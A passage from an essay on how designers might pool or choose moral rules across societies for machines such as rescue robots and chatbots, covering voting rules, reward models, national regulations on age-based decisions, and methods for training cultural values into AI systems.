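That reply rules out abuses that threaten a society's stability, but it is less convincing about abuses that don't. The paper itself notes that a society can be stable because of coercion or habit. People who are too weak to protest seldom start a conflict, so a society might neglect its frail old people for generations without risking its stability. To object to that, a designer would need a value besides stability, such as Wong's reciprocity or the human rights that Gabriel hopes people can agree on.

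Customization also works best when communities live apart. If an earthquake collapses a hotel in Seoul, Koreans, Britons and Mexicans may be trapped together. A rescue robot cannot apply a different rule to each of them, because saving one may mean leaving another, and the guests have no time to negotiate. Somebody must therefore choose the robot's rule before the earthquake, by a procedure that people who dislike the result could still accept.

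## Making one rule from several societies' answers

A designer choosing a rescue robot's rule about age has four broad options. She can pool the preferences of people from every society and build in the resulting rule, give the robot a different rule in each place, forbid it to consider age anywhere, or leave the choice to the people it will affect.

Pooling sounds the most democratic, but she would still have to decide how to count, and the same answers can produce different winners.

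### Counting the same answers in different ways

Suppose the robot could follow one of three policies. Under Y it saves the younger person, under O it saves the older one, and under E it treats ages equally and draws lots. In an invented survey, 100 people from three societies rank these policies, and everyone within a society gives the same ranking.

| Society | Respondents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
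|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | Y | E | O |
| B | 30 | E | O | Y |
| C | 25 | O | E | Y |

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Plurality, the simplest, counts only first choices, so Y wins with 45 votes against 30 for E and 25 for O, even though 55 people rank Y last.

Pairwise majority compares the policies two at a time. E beats Y by 55 to 45 and beats O by 75 to 25, so E wins.

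The Borda count gives each option points for its position in each ranking. With three options, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. E gets 45 + 60 + 25 = 130 points, Y gets 90 and O gets 80, so E wins again.

If each society casts one vote for its favourite, the result is a three-way tie. If the survey leaves out E and makes everyone choose between the young and the old, as the Moral Machine did, O beats Y by 55 to 45. So each of the three policies can win without anybody changing their mind.

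E is a good candidate for a rule that everyone has to live with, because nobody ranks it last. But a Borda count can overrule a majority's first choice. If A had 55 respondents, B 25 and C 20, more than half would rank Y first, yet E would beat it by 125 points to 110. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the people in A prefer Y to E. They may think E is almost as good as Y or almost as bad as O, and their rankings would be the same in both cases.

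### Who gets counted

Now suppose that A supplies 70 of the 100 respondents, B 18 and C 12. Y wins by plurality, wins both of its pairwise contests by 70 to 30, and wins the Borda count with 140 points against 118 for E and 42 for O. Only the rule of one vote per society still gives a tie. Opinion within each society has not changed, so the difference in results comes from how many people the survey recruited in each one.

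The Moral Machine's visitors found the website for themselves, so a designer who gave every answer equal weight would favour countries where many people are online and like that sort of game. She could weight countries by population instead, but India and China would then have about a third of the votes between them. With one vote per country, a person in Iceland would count well over three thousand times as much as a person in India. She can't use statistics to decide which of these is fair, because that depends on how much political weight a person or a nation should have.

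People may also answer dishonestly once they know that their answers will set policy. In the sample with 55, 25 and 20 respondents, E narrowly wins the Borda count. If 20 people from A pretend to prefer O to E, E drops to 105 points and Y wins with 110. If all 55 do the same, O wins with 120 points, the result they like least.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, a 2022 paper on voting rules for machines, concludes that very few rules prevent such manipulation if voters may rank the options in any order. This agrees with a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. When at least three options can win, any rule that doesn't use chance either makes one voter a dictator or gives somebody a reason to lie in some situation. Casual visitors to a website probably don't calculate in this way, but lobby groups might.

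### A voting system for driverless cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working version of the pooling option. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, and their system has four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences from those choices.
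3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. When an accident is unavoidable, use the combined model to choose among the outcomes the car can still bring about.

In the second step, the program describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls, the number of elderly men and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It then estimates how much weight a person gives to each feature. If *β* is the person's list of weights and *x* and *z* are the features of two outcomes, the person prefers *x* to *z* with probability

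Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the two weighted totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If *x* is ahead by one unit, it is 84%.

The third step averages the weights from all 1.3 million people's models. The car can then work out a total for each outcome and pick the highest in a fraction of a second. It would not have time to run every person's model separately.

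Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters within their combined model. The outcome with the highest total would win under plurality, the Borda count and the usual pairwise methods. This seems to remove the difficulty in the invented survey only because the model assumes that the public is a single body of opinion, scattered at random around one set of average weights. Societies A, B and C are three separate camps, and the averaging removes their disagreement. The researchers suggest that a mixture of several models might be more accurate, but acknowledge that their theory would not apply to it.

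To see how much the averaging loses, they compared the combined model with a Borda count over the individual models, estimated by sampling. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. The agreement is impressive, but it is between two calculations, and nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those dilemmas. The individual models are also rough, because each is based on about 14 choices. In a simulation with 30 choices per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time.

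Averaging can also favour people whose answers are very consistent, because the program gives them large weights. For example, two people might lean slightly towards saving the old, each with a weight of −0.5 on youth, while a third nearly always saves the young, with a weight of +2. The average is about +0.33, so the car saves the young against the wishes of two of the three.

Usually, though, a minority is more at risk. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses the averaging method in a simplified population of two groups. Even when everyone answers honestly, the smaller group gets its way in a smaller proportion of disputed cases than its share of the population, and that proportion falls as the groups' views grow further apart. When people exaggerate their views strategically, the majority wins every disputed case whenever the answers settle into a stable pattern.

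A designer could avoid both problems by having the machine pick one respondent at random and do what that person wanted. In the first invented sample, the robot would follow Y 45% of the time, E 30% and O 25%. Nobody would gain by lying, and each group would have influence in proportion to its size. But the robot could follow different rules in two identical earthquakes, which would be hard to explain to the families.

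### The election inside a reward model

Chatbot developers also pool people's preferences, though they seldom call it voting. They collect *preference data*, records of which of two machine answers people judged better. They use this data to train a *reward model* to score answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by a Borda count if its training data doesn't record who made each judgment. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but is absent from the data, such as the judge's identity, income or culture.

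The result follows from how developers fit the model. It gives every answer *a* a single score *u(a)*, and predicts that people will prefer *a* to *b* with probability

e^*u(a)* / (e^*u(a)* + e^*u(b)*).

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the data as well as possible. If people compare every pair equally often, the predictions fit best when each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers with the highest scores are those with the highest average win rate, which is the Borda count on a different scale.

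Suppose the respondents in the first invented sample compare chatbot answers that recommend Y, E or O. E wins 55% of its comparisons with Y and 75% of those with O, an average of 65%. Y averages 45% and O averages 40%. These averages are half the earlier Borda totals of 130, 90 and 80, so the fitted model puts E first, Y second and O last. Because the model gives each answer a single score, it cannot represent three camps, and it predicts that people prefer Y to O about 53% of the time when only 45% of them do.

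A developer who recorded each judge's society could train separate models, but would then have to choose openly between the three rankings. If she doesn't record it, the ranking she gets depends on the mix of judges she happened to hire. With 70 judges from A, for example, the same procedure would put Y first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students never find out how they could pay for college. The researchers also prove that no method can always work out from comparisons between answers how strongly people feel on average, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much.

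The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Real datasets are finite and their pairs aren't drawn that way, so a real reward model will only approximate a Borda count. It will still combine the judges' conflicting answers in a way that nobody chose.

Their own remedy is a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tried it on a dataset in which some judges had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, but they did not label which judgments were which. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data came only from judges of helpfulness, and 77% when it came only from judges of harmlessness. The figure fell to 53% on the combined data, which showed that the model had detected the judges' different standards.

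They then ranked answers by the pessimistic end of each range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the most cautious version of the new model. For the rescue robot, a wide range of scores would show the designer that people disagree about Y and O, and a pessimistic ranking would tend to favour E, though it wouldn't show whether caution is the right way to settle a moral dispute.

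Later papers have changed the aggregation rule. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues, replaces the single score with a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, then looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. This gives E in the first invented sample. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, infers groups from the data and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. That protects a minority such as C, but it would also protect a very small group with extreme views.

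### A different rule in each place

Separate rules would give A, B and C their first choices, which no pooled rule can do. The designer also wouldn't have to decide how many votes each society deserves.

Letting each country set its own rule might change less than people expect. If each country adopted its majority's answer to the Moral Machine's forced choice, robots in all 117 countries that Ng and Kasneci checked would save the younger person. Local rules about age would differ only if the question allowed equal treatment, or if countries based their rules on something other than a survey, such as law or religion.

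A more serious objection is that a local rule can entrench the way a majority treats its minorities. "The local rule" usually means the rule of the largest or most powerful group in a place. Suppose most people in a country want the young saved first, but a small minority depends on a few elders who still speak its language and know its rites. The majority's rule would harm that minority much more than anyone else. The majority might also approve of a rule that puts migrants last, and following local rules would then mean accepting it.

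Asking each community's leaders doesn't necessarily help. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that special rights for cultural groups can strengthen men's control over women, partly because the people who speak for a group tend to be its more powerful men. If those men are also old, they have an interest in a rule that saves the old.

Local rules therefore need limits that a local majority cannot change. Some governments forbid rules that distinguish between young and old, at least for cars.

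### Forbidding the distinction

Germany was the first country to write ethical rules for automated driving. Its transport minister appointed fourteen experts, chaired by a former constitutional judge, to draft them. Rule 9 of the report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. A car therefore would not be allowed to base its decision on either the ideal of youth and strength or the ideal of wisdom and age. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explained why in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he replied that human dignity is inviolable and that cars should not decide by such characteristics.

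The commission relied on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat the victims as mere instruments.

Even so, Rule 9 says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk when no one yet knows who will be harmed. A rule that put saving the young first would not lower everyone's risk, because it would raise the risk for an 80-year-old from the day it took effect. Norman Daniels's argument about whole lives is one reply, but it is weak for people who are already old when the rule begins.

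The commission could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. The rubble case is more like these than like the hijacked airliner, because the robot doesn't kill the person it fails to reach. The argument against sacrificing people is therefore weaker in the rubble case, though someone could still object that ranking victims by age insults the dignity of old people.

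The ban has since become law. The government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), required cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Parliament passed the act in summer 2021 with the same clause, which Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) quote in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. Age almost certainly counts as a personal characteristic, but they complain that the act doesn't define the term, so a manufacturer can't tell whether crossing the road illegally counts too.

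The ban agrees with what most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose when equal treatment was an option, although it appears to conflict with public opinion as the Moral Machine measured it. Neither result should worry the ban's defenders much, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

However, a ban isn't neutral, because in the invented survey it amounts to imposing E on everyone, including the 45 people who prefer Y. It also leaves open what the machine should do instead. A car can brake and stay in its lane, but a robot that hears two people calling has to go towards one of them. If it always goes to the nearer one, it may favour people who live on the lower floors.

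Other authorities have been less explicit or have approached the problem differently:

- In Europe, an independent expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which treats dilemmas mainly as a matter of how cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary driving. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a clause much like the German one.
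- China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for automated driving in July 2025. According to Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, they give priority to human life inside and outside the vehicle and tell developers to minimize harm when an accident is unavoidable. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* notes that they cover every level of automation, from emergency assistance to full self-driving.
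- In Japan, where robot taxis are just coming into use, a traffic-safety association observes in IATSS's *レベル４自動運転車の安全な普及のためのガイドライン* (2026) that it is still unclear how safe such cars must be and who is responsible after an accident.

The Chinese instruction to minimize harm could support either side. It favours the young if harm means years of life lost, but gives no reason to choose between one young person and one old one if harm means deaths. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, quotes a member of the ethics committee behind the guidelines as saying that developers must fully consider the public's values, and Chinese visitors to the Moral Machine mostly spared the young. But an opponent of age rules could cite the general norms for AI in the science ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), which are meant to avoid bias and discrimination.

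### A minimum for every country

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, tried to set limits for the whole world. In November 2021 its 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It is based on human rights and human dignity, calls for inclusion regardless of age and many other characteristics, and states that as a rule people should not hand over life and death decisions to AI systems.

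Governments that disagree about a great deal accepted this text, so it is the closest thing so far to the worldwide consensus Gabriel hoped for, although the United States was not a member at the time. The governments could accept it partly because it is general and not legally binding. A government that wanted robots to save the young first could still argue that giving everyone a fair share of life is not discrimination. The minorities who most need protection from a local majority would have to rely on governments that the majority may control.

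The clause about life and death decisions is more useful to the designer, because it suggests that a person should choose between the two voices. There is often time for this in a rescue, though not in a car about to crash. The robot could report what it has found and let an operator decide. The operator may be biased or inconsistent, and would also need some guidance about age, but the family could at least question them afterwards.

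### Leaving the choice to the people affected

The German commission also worried about deciding in advance. It describes a driver on a mountain road who comes upon children playing and can save them only by steering over the cliff. The driver could choose to give up his own life, but if a programmer had made that choice for him, someone else would have decided that he should die, even if the decision was morally correct.

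That supports letting people decide about their own lives, but giving owners control over their cars is a poor way to do it, because a car's settings also affect pedestrians who never agreed to them. A register would suit the rubble case better. Residents of an earthquake zone could record in advance that they would want a younger person to be rescued first, much as people register as organ donors. An old woman who signed would be giving up her place voluntarily, without a majority demanding it. If nobody under the rubble had signed, the robot would draw lots. However, relatives or underfunded hospitals might pressure old people to sign.

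People can also decide as a group. Some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine voting system helped build a similar one for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions each, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Unlike most people who play the Moral Machine, an online game about car crashes, these voters knew the work and were affected by the results.

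A city could choose its rescue robot's rule in the same way, using a panel with seats for old people, parents, rescue workers and local minorities. The panel could hear the arguments and would be easier to hold to account than a million anonymous visitors. But somebody has to allocate the seats, and if the members still disagree after discussion, they will need a rule for combining their views, ideally one they agree on before they know which policy it favours.

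## Training the chosen principles into a machine

Suppose a city's panel has agreed that its rescue robots should save the younger person first, unless the older one is much easier to reach. A programmer could write most of this rule in a few lines of code. But the robot must also judge who is younger, decide what "much easier" means and handle cases the panel never discussed, such as a man who begs it to save his father first. A chatbot gets far too wide a range of questions for anyone to write a rule for each. Developers therefore train such machines on text, people's behaviour, people's judgments or written principles, often using several of these in turn. At every stage, the machine can pick up one culture's values without anyone intending it to.

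### Learning from text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The text is full of moral opinions, and the model absorbs them even though nobody marks the text as right or wrong.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, gave an early demonstration. Far more capable models have since replaced the one they used, but their method is easy to follow. A program turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To judge an action such as murdering people, it compares the question "Should I murder people?" with a positive and a negative answer. The score is

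cos(*yes*, *question*) − cos(*no*, *question*),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the question has a similarity of 0.5 to "yes" and 0.6 to "no", the score is −0.1, which counts against the action. Because "Is it okay to" and "Should I" can give different results, the program averages the scores over ten such questions. It gave killing people a negative score and killing time a positive one.

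The researchers then retrained the program on other texts, including books printed since 1510, the Bible and the constitutions of 193 countries. Fitzgeorge-Balfour reports in *The moral machine* that after training on newspapers from 1987 to 1997, the program rated marrying and becoming a good parent extremely highly. After training on news from 2008 and 2009, it rated them somewhat lower, and rated going to work and school higher.

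The questions were the same each time, so the different ratings must have come from the training. The differences are weaker evidence that people's values changed, because the score measures which words belong together rather than what people believe, and newspapers may have printed more stories about jobs and schools.

Text also over-represents people who write and publish. Most people in the sixteenth century left no books, and a constitution records what its drafters wanted. A machine trained on accounts of Guo Ju's plan to bury his son would learn that he was praised as a model of filial piety. It would not learn that the story frightened children unless one of them later wrote about it, as Lu Xun did. Today's models learn from internet text, in which English is heavily over-represented.

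### Learning from behaviour

People do not always act in line with what they write, so a machine might learn more by watching them. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this at the University of Washington. *Culturally-attuned AI* compares the machine to a child who picks up the values of the culture it grows up in.

Researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks, each on their own side of a kitchen, make as much onion soup as they can in 60 seconds. In the first round, the participant had onions close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further for them and regularly called for help. The participant could pass an onion across a small bridge, but lost time by doing so. Participants did not know that the other cook was a computer program.

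Latino participants passed 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. In the second round everyone played on the harder side, and a random half received help. In the third round everyone returned to the easier side. The people who had received help shared about twice as much as they had in the first round, while the others hardly changed. A minute of help therefore changed people's behaviour by about as much as the difference between the two groups.

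To turn this behaviour into values, the researchers used *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies what earns a reward and the machine works out how to behave. The inverse method starts from behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it:

1. The program guesses how rewarding each feature of the game is, such as having onions in one's own pot or seeing the other cook with an onion.
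2. It trains an artificial player to collect as much of this reward as possible.
3. It compares the situations that this player gets into with those that the human players got into.
4. It adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference, and repeats the process.

The researchers trained a separate artificial player on each group. For the player trained on White participants, an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 8% as much as an onion in its own pot, compared with 27% for the player trained on Latino participants.

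The machine learns rewards instead of copying movements, so it can act in situations it has never seen. The player trained on Latino participants also put more value on sharing in six other kitchen layouts. The researchers then gave the artificial players an income and let them decide, at each step, whether to donate one unit of money to a poorer player. The one trained on Latino participants donated more often. For this test, the researchers had to tell the program to treat onions and money as two examples of a resource.

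The experiment shows that the method can detect a difference in behaviour and carry it over to a new task, but it is weaker evidence about culture. The standard deviations within the groups (0.28 and 0.21) were larger than the difference between their averages, so many White participants shared more than many Latino ones. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers mention gender as another possible influence on sharing. Participants were paid the same whatever they did in the game, so helping did not reduce their earnings. They also did not play the donation game, so it is unknown whether the two groups would have differed there as their artificial counterparts did.

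The designer's assumptions affect what the program can learn, because the designer chooses the list of features. The researchers described the game to the program in 18 numbers, mostly about where the cook was and who had an onion. None of these numbers could represent gratitude or shame, so the program could not have learned that these matter to anybody. It could not learn people's reasons either. A robot with the same limitation that watched passengers in Osaka give up their seats to old people might wrongly conclude that the passengers would want old people rescued first.

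An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), proposed that a machine should acquire the "moral, ethical, and cultural codes" of the community it works in. The published version describes its results more cautiously, as a proof of concept for one kind of altruism. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests in a University of Washington article (2025) that a company could use such data to tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that learned from real communities would also learn their prejudices. They propose filters for discriminatory behaviour, but someone would have to decide what to filter, and people in different societies disagree about that.

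### Learning from people's judgments

Since a chatbot's reward model works roughly like a Borda count, it matters whom the developers hire to compare answers.

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of only about 40 contractors. In a small survey of them, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and had passed a test of how well they agreed with those researchers, so the model learned a mixture of the employer's values and the workers' own that nobody could easily separate.

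Researchers have since built datasets with a wider range of raters. For PRISM (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in or living in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. The dataset records who gave each rating, so developers can see whose preferences they are using. But the conversations were mostly in English, and people who take part in online studies may not be typical of their countries.

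Community Alignment (2025), by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, contains almost 200,000 comparisons of model answers by people in five countries. The researchers found that the answers of 21 leading models varied much less than people's preferences did. Adding more raters cannot solve this problem, because if every answer advises a daughter to put her own career first, a rater who thinks she should care for her father cannot express that view. The researchers therefore had the models write deliberately different answers for people to choose between.

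People's choices may reveal little about their values, even when they have a wide range of answers to choose from. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons people gave for their preferences in the PRISM conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy (people could give several reasons). Even for the pairs of answers that differed most in values, only 10.4% of the explanations mentioned values.

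A rater who picks the clearer of two answers also rewards the moral view it expresses, so values can enter training unnoticed. If a model writes more fluently about views that are common in its training text, the ratings could strengthen those views even if no rater endorses them.

Yao and colleagues built their own dataset, Re³Culture, to collect values more directly. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose realistic questions they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each question, they ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer and listed what a good answer should avoid. They also had to keep their own views separate from what they thought their community expected.

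Some of the findings cast doubt on using questionnaires to train machines. A person's answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete case only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. On average across the four cultures, people ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and justice, but far below it in personal life choices. Differences between age groups, regions and other groups within a culture were nearly as large as those between cultures (0.306 against 0.354 on the researchers' measure).

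Before any participant saw the dataset's questions, the researchers used language models to remove those that seemed unlikely to reveal cultural differences. One requirement for keeping a question was that the models gave substantially different answers when they played members of different cultures. This filtering probably favours differences that language models already predict, and it may leave out both common ground and differences that the models don't predict.

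### Learning from written principles

Developers can also write down what they want and train a model to follow it. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, described such a method, called constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the improved version. The model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace many of the comparisons that people would otherwise make. The method makes the intended values public, so outsiders can object to them.

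*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's current principles for Claude and, according to its preface, "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic does not try to settle which moral theory is true. Where ethical traditions disagree, it wants Claude to give special weight to those that stress cooperation, compromise and terms for living together that a wide range of people could accept. This resembles Gabriel's search for principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair.

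Claude's approach is a sensible policy for a product with users in many countries, but it is not neutral. Someone who believes that God commands her to care for her parents may not see that duty as open to compromise. She could accept the approach as a way for strangers to get along but reject it as advice on what she owes her parents.

The people who write and review the principles also come from particular backgrounds. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers named in the constitution's acknowledgements are Catholic clergymen. No group of fifteen could represent the world's moral traditions, though two clergymen don't make the document Catholic. A model's earlier training also affects how it interprets the text. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from human writing, so words such as "respect"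 and "fair" already have associations when the model first applies a principle that contains them. The company adds that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. A manufacturer that built a rescue robot on one of these models could not assume that the published principles applied.

Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, the model should by default answer moral questions by explaining the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking sides. It should clearly state a moral judgment that the overwhelming majority of people across cultures would share, such as that torturing animals for fun is wrong. It is difficult to decide which judgments have such broad agreement. Nearly everyone agrees that children owe their parents something, but a developer who wrote "children must house their parents in old age" would be treating one tradition's norm as universal.

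In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. The exercise can reveal a principle that many people reject, but it included only a few dozen people from most of the countries surveyed, and OpenAI made the final decisions.

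### Adapting a finished model

A rescue service in Seoul or a hospital in Mexico City usually cannot train a large model from scratch, but it can adapt an existing one. The cheapest way is *persona prompting*, which means asking a language model to answer as a member of a named country or group.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. It uses MultiTP, a multilingual set of dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, in which a model must answer A or B. The error score combines six preferences, including those for saving the young, the fit and the larger group. For each preference, the researchers compare how often the model saves that side with how often people in the country do, and take the difference between the two shares. The score is the square root of the sum of the six squared differences.

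Microsoft's Phi-4 model had an average error of 0.454 across 20 countries. Giving it a paragraph about each country's average values reduced the error only to 0.452. Having it answer as six detailed personas and averaging the results reduced the error to 0.364, but with one-sentence personas it was 0.460, so the result depended heavily on how the personas were written. The researchers also cite evidence that personas change a model's moral decisions more than the same characteristics change people's, which exaggerates differences between groups.

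Their own method, DISCA, treats the personas as a small survey panel and leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. From World Values Survey data, a program writes four personas for each country: someone under 36, someone aged 36 to 55, someone over 55 and an average citizen of any age. Each has ten traits, such as religiosity, trust in strangers and national pride.
2. The model considers each dilemma without a persona and then as each of the four. The program records how strongly it leans towards B over A, and repeats this with the options swapped in case the model favours whichever comes first.
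3. The program averages the four personas' leanings into a consensus.
4. It tries 128 small random changes to the consensus, in two separate runs of 64, and gives more weight to those that suit the personas. Moving a persona's view further away than it was from the model's original answer counts 2.25 times as much as bringing it equally closer.
5. It compares the results of the two runs. If the squared difference between them is *V*, it multiplies their average by e^(−*V*/0.04). Results of 0.10 and 0.12 leave 99% of the change, while 0.10 and 0.40 leave about a tenth.
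6. It adds what is left of the change to a blend of the consensus and the model's leaning without a persona.
7. After 50 dilemmas, it begins to pull each new answer towards a running average of its earlier answers for the same country. By the last of 310 dilemmas, this average has 93% of the weight.

The reason for shrinking the change is that a divided panel is a less reliable guide. Suppose each persona's leaning is the country's true leaning plus an independent random error with variance *τ*². If the true leaning is a distance Δ from the model's original one and there are *N* personas, the best fraction of the way to move towards the consensus is

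Δ² / (Δ² + *τ*²/*N*).

With four personas and Δ = 1, this is 80% if the variance is 1 and 50% if it is 4. The program can't use the formula directly because nobody knows Δ, so steps 4 and 5 follow only its general shape.

The formula treats disagreement between the young and old personas as error around a single national view. But on a question about whether to save the young or the old, the generations might really disagree. Averaging their answers would then repeat the problem of pooling societies A, B and C.

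DISCA reduced the average error on all seven models tested, by 10% to 24% on six of them and by 3% on the smallest. The results for Phi-4 show how much the reduction varied by country.

| Country | Error before | Error with DISCA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.497 | 0.243 | −51% |
| Japan | 0.395 | 0.195 | −51% |
| China | 0.407 | 0.214 | −47% |
| Ethiopia | 0.615 | 0.485 | −21% |
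| Mexico | 0.485 | 0.420 | −13% |
| Brazil | 0.274 | 0.299 | +9% |
| Iran | 0.397 | 0.530 | +34% |

Phi-4 came closer to people's answers in 18 of the 20 countries, all but Brazil and Iran. The researchers' checks on two other models suggest that much of the improvement came from something other than the country's values. When they replaced a country's profile with that of a random country or the most dissimilar one, the average error rose by at most 0.003 on the smaller model and by about 0.02 on the larger one.

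DISCA's benefit probably comes partly from making the model less extreme. A model that saves the same side nearly every time is far from matching a population in which a quarter of the answers go the other way. The researchers found that simply making the original model less confident, by an amount chosen using the human answers, beat DISCA on four of the seven models. The disagreement step in the paper's title contributed almost nothing, and removing the change from steps 4 and 5 slightly lowered the average error on all seven models. Nearly all the benefit came from averaging the personas and from the running average.

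DISCA made the answers about age worse in the two models for which the researchers kept full records. The average error on the preference for saving the young rose from 11.8 to 13.3 percentage points in one model and from 15.5 to 24.6 in the other. Using the personas' consensus alone produced even larger errors (16.4 and 26.8), so the personas themselves had moved the answers in the wrong direction. This may be partly because none of the ten traits concerns old people. A designer who saw only the overall score might install DISCA in a rescue robot without realizing that it moved the robot's answers about age further from local opinion.

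Some researchers train a model on conversations between personas. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had language models act out social scenes adapted to different cultures, then used the conversations as training data. They report closer agreement with surveyed values, and such data is much cheaper than recruiting people. However, a model trained this way may learn another model's misconceptions about a culture. Yao and colleagues found that their simulated participants varied less than their real ones. The simulated participants' views were also closer to what people thought their community expected than to people's own views, and generally closer to the views of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. A model trained on such simulations to discuss ageing parents might mostly learn the views that the parents' children are expected to hold.

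### Three ways to answer when people disagree

A developer who has good data about a moral disagreement must still decide how the model should use that data. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three possibilities. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she must take in her 82-year-old father, who can no longer live alone, or may move him into a care home.

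An *Overton pluralistic* model gives the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that are acceptable in public debate. Its answer to her might be that many people think children owe their parents care at home, that others think good professional care fulfils the same duty, and that others give more weight to her own health and work. This is informative if the question is new to her, but too vague if she has been thinking about it for a month, because it doesn't help her choose. The developer also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Some people believe that daughters must care for their parents and sons need not, and the developer must either have the model present this view as a respectable option or leave out a belief that many families live by.

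A *steerably pluralistic* model adapts to a community that the user or developer names. If the woman says she is from Singapore, the model might use the principle that people there are encouraged to look after their parents' well-being as a family responsibility, which Yao and colleagues give their participants as an example. But this principle doesn't settle whether a care home would meet that responsibility, and a model that answers with a cliché about Asian families is stereotyping her. She may be asking because she disagrees with what her relatives expect. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn against using their method to decide family matters, and against ever inferring a person's values from nationality. They would rather have a system follow the preferences users state. That is better, although a model that follows her stated values too closely may only repeat what she already thinks.

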